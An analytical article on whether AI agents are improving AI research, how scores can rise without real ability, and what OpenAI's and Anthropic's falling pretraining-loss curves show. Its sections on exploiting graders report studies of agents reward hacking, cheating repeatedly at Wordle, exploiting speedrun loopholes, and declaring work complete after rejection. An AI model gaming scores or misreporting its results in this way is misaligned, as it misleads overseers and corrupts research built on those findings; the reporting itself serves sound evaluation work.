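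The comparison sets a high bar for the agents because SDPO is a published success, and human researchers try many ideas that never reach a paper. A typical human team with the same budget might also have fallen well short. But overstated results would be a problem even if the agents had as many good ideas as people, because the next round of research would build on false findings.

CRUX, a Princeton project, tested whether agents could carry out whole research projects. It gave them two questions from unpublished AI research and had the original researchers judge the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. MINT Research notes that CRUX's method is a useful check on the claims of Anthropic and Weco because the judges know the problem well and there is no fixed score to optimise.

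According to the trade publication R&D World, neither agent used even half of its $3,000 budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of their review tools and were poor at abandoning approaches that weren't working. When CRUX repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent instead spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it could not use.

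A better scaffold might help with some of this. AIDE²'s outer agent found a partial remedy for dead ends. The final agent tries a different strategy on its best solution every five steps, even if the current strategy is still working. But the agent needs a score to tell which solution is best and which strategies to favour. CRUX's agents had only reviewers that disagreed with one another, so they would also have needed to judge which reviewer to believe.

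Agents can propose useful methods when they have good measures of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the behaviours they targeted, and the gains carried over to a held-out benchmark. The agents had to optimise several safety benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general capability. Without the capability requirement, an agent could make a model safer by making it less useful.

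Results on larger collections of research problems are similar to those from Epoch AI's test. MLS-Bench contains 140 tasks from 12 fields and requires a better machine-learning method, not just a higher score on one problem. In *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes the results as not very encouraging. In FrontierML, a November 2026 benchmark from Synthetic Sciences, five models had 12 hours each on 25 research challenges and could design their own experiments and measures. All five fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

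Results like these quickly become outdated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models are rapidly gaining the abilities that matter for AI research and that those abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Narrow skills can have broad effects

None of these experiments tested whether a system that had improved at AI research had also improved at law or medicine. AIDE²'s gains extended to weather forecasting, so they were not confined to AI, but a program could still grade every held-out task. A direct test would be to give the starting agent and the final agent one of CRUX's questions and ask the original authors to compare the two resulting papers. If the authors saw no difference, the gains would look confined to work that a program can grade.

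An agent with narrow skills could still help build models that improve broadly. Muon, for example, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun but has since helped to train large models that do many kinds of work. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time applied to everything Gemini learns in training. An agent could contribute improvements like these without being able to do unrelated work, such as drafting a contract.

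In METR's experiment, agents mostly adjusted settings, many of which suit only one small model and one target loss. If agents got faster at finding only such changes, speedrun records would keep falling while the models that people use hardly improved. So far, these changes are better evidence for narrow self-improvement than the agents' failures at open-ended research. Those failures show that AI can't yet do some of the work, but the improvements it does find could still apply broadly.

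## How a score can rise without the ability it measures

Any automatic score, whether a benchmark result, a training time or a pretraining loss, can improve while the ability it stands for stays the same. For example, an agent can keep breaking speedrun records with tricks that help only one small model. This problem matters more in a self-improving system than in ordinary software development, because the system uses the score to choose which changes to keep.

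Suppose that of every 100 changes an agent proposes, four improve its ability, two exploit a flaw in the grader and the other 94 do nothing. A loop that keeps whatever raises the score will keep six changes, so exploits make up 2% of the proposals but a third of the changes kept. The next version of the agent inherits them, and if the flaw is still there, the next round will select for exploits again. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since it makes all high-scoring attempts more likely, including those that cheated.

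Not every misleading rise involves cheating. Some are accidents, and others are real improvements that apply to little beyond the test.

### Leaked questions and look-alike tasks

Developers pretrain models on text from the web, where people post test questions and answers. A model that has seen an answer may be able to reproduce it without being able to work it out. If a model can solve half the questions on a test without having seen the answers, but 10% of the questions have leaked and it gets all of those right, it will score 55%. Leaks are usually accidental, but publishing a score while knowing about the leak is deceptive.

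In tests of research ability, the discovery a model is asked to make can leak to it beforehand. Two models in Epoch AI's InnovationEval already knew the method they were supposed to invent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score on TasteVal, a test of taste in choosing experiments. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that this score might involve some leakage.

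A developer can also keep every test question out of the training data but train the model on thousands of similar tasks. The model then gets better at those tasks, but its score becomes a poor guide to anything else. For example, the ARC Prize foundation uses a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 to test general reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 10.3% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model. The comparison is loose because the two scores may come from different puzzles. But such a small model can't have learned much besides how to solve puzzles like these, so its higher score isn't evidence of greater general ability.

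### Exploiting the grader

Reward hacking is the most clearly deceptive way to raise a score, because the agent presents an exploit as if it had done the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that agents frequently submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. Reviewers judged that 57.1% of runs by the seven leading agents in the test involved reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

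Other tests give much lower figures. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models completed more than 86% of the tasks, so a model can do well without cheating. However, later models may not avoid exploits as consistently, since the newer Claude Fable 5 has set records in a speedrun partly by exploiting loopholes in the speedrun's rules.

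These percentages depend on the models and on how easy it is to cheat on the tests, so they are not general rates. A real research task may contain subtler shortcuts than the planted ones, or none. Still, the problem is not new, and it affects models from more than one company. METR had reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 exploited tasks involving timing or measurement.

An agent that keeps its memory may also repeat an exploit once it has found one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row. The games included a hidden way to cheat, and the models kept their memory from game to game. Three models cheated, often only after several games, and two never did in this setup. Once a model had cheated, it was almost certain to do so again. A self-improving agent that passes its notes to its successor could pass on an exploit in the same way. But selecting for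 high scores doesn't always increase reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues found less of it after AIDE²'s rewrites.

When the grader is another AI model, an agent can get too high a score without tampering with anything. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This may be the hardest cause of inflated scores to detect, because nobody has an answer key to check the output against.

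### The luckiest of many variants

A score can also be too high by chance. Suppose an agent's true accuracy is 50%, meaning that it would get half of all possible questions of some kind right. On a test of 500 such questions, it will rarely get exactly 250. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance deviation, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points

Suppose the agent produces 100 variants of itself, all exactly as good as the original, and that chance affects each variant's score independently. The average score will still be about 50%, but the highest of the 100 will, on average, be about 2.5 standard errors, or 5.6 points, above the true score. The loop will therefore select a variant that scored about 55.6% and record a gain of 5.6 points, although the agent's ability has not changed.

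If the winner gets 500 new questions, its expected score falls back to 50%, because its luck applied only to the old ones. The new score will still typically differ from 50% by about 2.2 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

Real variants share most of their code and answer the same questions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. That makes the error smaller than in this example. Some variants are also really better than others. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of one point:

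| Test length | Best of 100 variants: measured lead over the average | Its real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions | 6.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 5,000 questions | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |

The reported gain is half as large with the longer test, but the selected agent is better. A laboratory that compared two loops by their reported gains would therefore choose the one that produced the worse agent.

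Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The loop's final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the fixed set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

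In one setting, which used the Banking77 benchmark, the average reported gain for loops with 16 questions was 12.5 points. Held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below its starting point, which is indistinguishable from no change. One reason for the gap is that the models soon produced fewer useful rewrites. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, the first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones did. When most rewrites are harmful, a larger share of the apparent improvements are due to chance.

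Luck doesn't simply add up from round to round, because once a lucky version has won, each challenger has to beat its inflated score on the same questions. This may block some bad changes, but it may also block good ones. Using new questions in every round removes that barrier, but the loop can still go wrong. If every proposal is slightly harmful, the loop will still accept any that score higher by luck, so the system slowly gets worse while each accepted change looks like an improvement.

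Selection errors of this kind are much easier to correct than reward hacking, at least in the final report. Hu and Tang removed the average bias by scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. A single estimate was still off by about six points, which is as large as a typical gain. Their experiments changed only instructions, so the errors could be larger or smaller in loops that rewrite code.

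People can make the same mistake when they choose which result to publish. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running a test under different conditions until the number improves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* includes their comments and reports that OpenAI changed five published scores after launching GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI says scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, which would be a more innocent explanation. A few of the changes also favoured OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Either way, readers can't correct for selection unless they know how many runs there were.

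### More computation per question

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem half the time and a program can check its answers. With five independent attempts, it succeeds 97% of the time, because it fails only if all five attempts fail. Someone with a checker and the money for five attempts does get more problems solved, but the model is no better than before. The method also won't help with work that no program can check, such as a legal brief.

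A self-improving loop can produce this kind of gain without anyone intending it. If the loop doesn't penalize agents for using more computation, versions that make more attempts or reason for longer will tend to win. Hu and Tang cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found that scaffolds evolved by AI did not consistently beat simply using the same budget for more computation at test time.

A score can also rise when a system gets extra attempts and only the best one counts. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a scaffold for a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.8 played every game first. When it scored below 80 on a game, the stronger Claude Fable 5 played that game too, and the higher score counted. A rerun under this rule can raise the total but never lower it. Much of the 99% result is probably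 due to the scaffold and the stronger model, but some of it may be luck.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much a scaffold can change a score. Its games come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who are new to the game. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Other models have similar gaps:

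| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's results table doesn't label the setup behind the 97.7%, but the figure is far above Fable 5.2's standard score.)

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% at any reasoning setting on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. On the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. The main difference is that the adapted setup keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, the kind of change that had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

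OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the adapted setup is the fairer test, because OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and its products preserve it. On this view, the standard setup makes the model work out the game again after every move. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it keeps provider-specific settings out of its official scores so that the comparison is fair. It now reports results both with and without such settings.

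Neither number measures the model alone, since a model can't play a game without a scaffold. The 100% better shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do for someone who uses OpenAI's tools. It is also a real achievement. ARC Prize found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra, on the adapted setup, already used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. The 70.3% is better for comparing models, because every model uses the same scaffold. The ranking also depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the standard setup but trails it on the adapted one.

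The worst option is to compare scores from different setups. TNW points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the standard setup. On that setup, the gain between the models was 55 points, not 92. ARC Prize's results table puts both figures in the same column, so anyone who plotted it would greatly overstate the improvement between July and September. An index that combines benchmarks, such as a company's own capability index, can inherit this kind of error.

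OpenAI's adapted setup uses memory, which helps with most long tasks, so it is not strongly fitted to the test. Schema is more specialised. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. This is an excellent way to play games with fixed rules, and it may also help with some scientific problems. It would probably help less with managing a team, because nobody can write down the rules for that. The gain from such a scaffold is real, but it may be limited to certain kinds of task, and the game score alone can't show how limited it is.

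### How to recognise a genuine gain

No single test rules out all of these explanations, so it helps to know which ones each test leaves open.

**Held-out tasks** are the best remedy for selection luck, as long as nobody uses them to choose between versions. Each time a developer adjusts the system after seeing the results, the tasks become a little less independent of it. Private test sets slow this down, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis added more of them to its index the day after it published its results for GPT-6 Astra. But held-out tasks do little against reward hacking if they use the same kind of grader as the original tasks, because an exploit that works on the original tasks will probably work on the held-out ones.

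**New tasks written after training** rule out leaked answers. For example, OpenAI points to GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised challenge in the game Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. However, the model could have read a great deal about the first Slay the Spire, so a new task may still be a familiar kind of task. New tasks can also be easier or harder than the old ones, a problem human testers can help with. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two to ten people without special training attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task, and the test includes only tasks that at least two of them solved.

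**Transfer to a different domain** is the most direct evidence that a gain is broad. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, even on the standard setup. Yet TNW reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, the same as the model it replaced. It improved at some kinds of work and got worse at others. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 can still be real, but narrow. Success in one new domain, such as AIDE²'s in weather forecasting, also doesn't show that a gain extends to the rest.

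**Fixing the computation budget** shows whether a system has improved or has only used more computation. The budget should cover the whole run, because a higher effort setting doesn't always mean a higher total. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra cost about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and $26,000 at maximum effort, where it also scored much higher. The ARC Prize contest instead strictly limits the hardware and time that entrants' systems can use and gives them no internet access. The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, far too much to explain by luck.

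These limits apply only when the system takes the test. A team can still spend as much as it likes on training beforehand, or try hundreds of variants. It can also raise its score within a fixed budget by making its model cheaper to run. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes fitting a model with 176 billion weights onto the contest's hardware by removing parts of it and storing much of the rest at very low precision. This was one of many changes behind scores of 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It was useful engineering, but compressing a model doesn't make it better at reasoning.

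**Independent replication** can reveal a poor baseline. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited a tiny fraction of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. The model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. But before the edit, the model had repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems. Someone who ran the unedited model with its long reasoning mode off, the default setting, got 44% to 52%.

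The edit did fix something, but it mostly restored an ability the model already had. It also hardly transferred. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in this way, GPT-6 Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The re-run was informative because it changed a setting. An exact copy of the original experiment would probably have confirmed the sixfold gain. Outsiders also can't repeat experiments on unreleased company models, which matter most for recursive self-improvement.

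**Human review of accepted changes** can catch exploits and tricks that no score would reveal, as the NanoGPT speedrun's maintainer did with some of the agents' changes. But review is slow, and Anthropic's staff already can't keep up with the code Claude writes. Review also works much better for code than for weights. A reviewer can read a short patch and ask why it helps. GPT-6 Astra's edit to the small Qwen model changed nearly 130,000 weights, only 0.016% of the total, and reading them would not show what the edit did.

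## What falling pretraining loss shows

Pretraining loss avoids several of the problems that distort benchmark scores. Developers calculate it directly from the probabilities a base model assigns to text, so a better scaffold, extra attempts or a lenient grader can't improve it. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, which had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. One might expect an acceleration like this if AI were already speeding up AI development. But other things changed at OpenAI over the same period, and OpenAI measured the loss only on its own code.

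### Loss and perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss calculation using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The developer does this for every token in the test text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. This average is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity.

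For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to three correct tokens, the negative natural logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.07. The token given a probability of 0.1 accounts for over 70% of the total. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.9, so the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.9 equally likely tokens.

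Loss also measures compression. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, with few bits for tokens the model gave a high probability and many for tokens it gave a low one. The average number of bits per token is the loss divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A thousand tokens take about 1,430 bits at a loss of 0.99 and about 1,100 at a loss of 0.76.

Small per-token differences in loss add up over a long text. If the loss on a 100-token passage falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the model gives the passage a probability about three million (e¹⁵) times higher. This is why researchers care about changes in the second decimal place, although such a change does not make the model three million times better at anything.

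### Why the fall should slow down

Loss usually follows a scaling law as training compute grows:

loss = E + A ÷ C^α

C is compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. E is the irreducible part of the loss, which no amount of compute removes, because text is never completely predictable. A programmer could call a variable "total" or "sum", and even a perfect model can't always predict which. More compute shrinks only the reducible part, A ÷ C^α.

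The exponent α is small. If it is 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of only 11%. In this invented example, the irreducible and reducible parts both start at 0.5:

| Compute | Reducible part | Loss | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.946 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.397 | 0.897 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.354 | 0.854 | 0.043 |

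Halving the reducible part of the loss would take about a million times the compute. So if a developer multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, the loss falls by less each year. Better algorithms raise effective compute, so the loss still falls by less each year if algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate.

Over a short period, the speed of the fall is roughly

α × reducible part × ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

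The reducible part of the loss keeps shrinking, so even for the loss to fall at a constant speed, effective compute must grow by a larger factor each year. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, that yearly factor must be raised to at least the seventh power. If effective compute had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow by a factor of at least 3⁷, or about 2,200.

### OpenAI's curve

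Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss is the best single guide to progress in AI. He thinks the industry's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a huge amount of data. He therefore recommends tracking how good the compressors are to understand how AI is advancing.

Pretraining loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Another advantage is that a model can't lower its loss by reasoning for longer, since chain-of-thought reasoning (the working a model writes out before it answers) doesn't reduce perplexity.

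OpenAI has tracked pretraining loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

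Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. That corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so the model would be about as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Nothing in the mathematics makes that level special. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The forecast therefore relies on the past association between lower loss and greater ability, which isn't enough to predict which abilities will come next.

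*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to data OpenAI provided to METR. The data cover 13 models, and the fit leaves out an unreleased internal one. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

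The ratio is large partly because the earlier years were slow. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by about 0.08, nearly as much as four years at 0.022 a year would (about 0.09). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. By this measure, OpenAI's base models nearly stopped improving and then started improving again. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model at 0.76 in autumn 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is fast but much slower than 0.156.

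### Why the fall sped up

AI may have done some of the work of lowering pretraining loss. OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on coding agents, and pretraining involves plenty of the easily checked work that agents do well. In small-scale experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models with combinations of each year's public training recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted that many of the data improvements look like ones an automated researcher could find by training small models on different data and comparing the results. The gains from data may be smaller at full scale, since Patel and Han think careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything.

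AI assistance is a more plausible cause of the falls later in 2026 than of the first one, at the start of the break. A model that OpenAI released in early 2026 needed months of training first, so researchers must have settled its design in 2025. In late 2025, many staff at Anthropic still thought that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues'.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw proposes a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a base model called Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its earlier base models had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart, which is long enough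 for another large run if such runs take three to four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but considers it the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it.

The scaling law gives gw's account some support. Nobody has reported anything like a 2,200-fold yearly gain in effective compute. But if OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, its effective compute might earlier have grown by a factor of only 1.3 a year instead of 3. Multiplying the logarithm of 1.3 by seven gives growth of about sixfold a year, which a company could reach with more chips and a backlog of good ideas. This calculation assumes that the exponent and the irreducible part of the loss stayed the same, and a new kind of training data or model could have changed either.

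The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k for GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If another tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss of about 0.95, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens. An uncorrected switch could therefore have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4 and made the early part of the curve look too flat. It could not have caused the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

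The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI says it has only a small amount of held-out data. Ord also objects that recent models were trained with more emphasis on code. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, the loss on code would fall faster than the loss on other text.

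Patel and Han avoided this problem by comparing their models on ten easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. OpenAI's curve compares models that presumably also learned from different data. Holding the test files out of training doesn't fully solve this, because files in one codebase share libraries, names and coding conventions. If OpenAI began training on more of its other internal code, its models would get better at predicting the held-out files for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. There is no public evidence that it did, but the published figures don't rule it out.

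A backlog of human work, together with more compute, is the most convincing explanation of how the break began. It fits the timing and explains why the earlier years were so flat. AI assistance probably contributed more as the year went on. Measurement problems may have inflated the ratio, but they are unlikely to explain the whole change. Models at the low end of the curve also did things earlier ones could not, such as solving famous problems in mathematics.

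OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing more data. Raschka asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, extra compute would explain the drop in loss. If they lay well below it, the drop would have to come from better algorithms or data. Reporting loss per character would remove the effect of the tokenizer, and measuring it on contracts, medical texts and fiction would show whether loss also fell on text other than code.

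Neither of these would show whether people or AI found the improvements. For that, OpenAI would have to date each important change to its training recipe, say who or what proposed it, and retrain small models with the old and new recipes to measure how much each change lowered the loss. Waiting would also help, because if gw's explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of old ideas and spare chips.

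### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's data offer a partial check, because the company did not have the same backlog as OpenAI. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than the earlier models, and its capability score is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2.

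Each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the levels of the two curves, only their slopes. Techkoll reports that METR, which updated its analysis after Kaplan's post, thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

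This supports gw's account of why OpenAI's ratio is so high, since a company that never stalled shows a much milder change. But Anthropic's loss also appears to have started falling faster, which a backlog at OpenAI can't explain and more compute may not either. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted by 机器之心, says the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Better algorithms and data probably account for much of Anthropic's faster progress. That makes it more plausible that AI assistance contributed, though people could have found those improvements without it.

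### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan sees three drawbacks in such a limit. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A company can alter the loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. The limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

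The drawback that matters most for interpreting the curves is the one about reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures behind it, which combine pretraining loss with Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | About the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
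| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Reinforcement learning had taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5, a larger base model, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Progress in AI capabilities sped up between 2023 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI would have seemed to make hardly any progress in those years.

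In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction. The loss fell much faster, but METR sees no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in an index of its own. (METR did find a doubled pace at Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence and that much of it has several plausible readings.)

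GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher on the index. If every fall of that size were worth 10 points, a fall of 0.156 a year would add more than 50 points a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates the frontier trend at 16.6 points a year. One pair of models is a poor basis for converting loss into points, but something must have prevented most of the expected gain from appearing in the index.

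On 5 December 2026 METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from using more output tokens to reason for longer. Improving the second can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays almost the same. OpenAI's models have relied on the two in different proportions over time, and both capability indices let a model use as many tokens as it needs. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from longer reasoning until 2025 and mainly from better base models in 2026, overall capability could have risen steadily even though the loss fell suddenly.

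This hypothesis is sensible, but METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its reports. It also requires gains from longer reasoning to have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up. The two changes could be connected, since a company has to divide a limited number of researchers and chips between the two kinds of work. One way to test the hypothesis is to give old and new models the same small allowance of output tokens. If it is right, those scores should show a break in trend in 2026.

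### How much progress happens at a fixed loss

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any change in loss. Outsiders can't measure the loss of most commercial models, so Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They have between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights.

Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, adjusting for differences between tokenizers. Ivanov then used a linear equation to predict each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and the finished model's release date. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. For a given loss, a model released a year later scores 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0).

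The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era. The 6.9 points a year is 52% of that rate, with an interval of 35% to 75%, so open models would have kept improving at about half the pace even if base models had stopped getting better at predicting text.

The other half isn't necessarily due to pretraining. Companies that train better base models may also do more reinforcement learning, and a linear equation can't fully separate the two. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result transfers to the leading closed models. The share at OpenAI must have varied a great deal, since nearly all its progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came at an almost constant loss. Still, the 52% figure suggests that loss is relevant to capability, though it can't replace measuring capability directly.

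### Does lower loss on code mean broader ability?

Lower loss on code is decent evidence that a model also predicts other kinds of text better. Ivanov calculated loss separately on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice among them hardly changed the 52% figure. This weakens Ord's objection that models now train with more emphasis on code. However, individual datasets didn't always correlate as strongly, and OpenAI's internal code is a single dataset.

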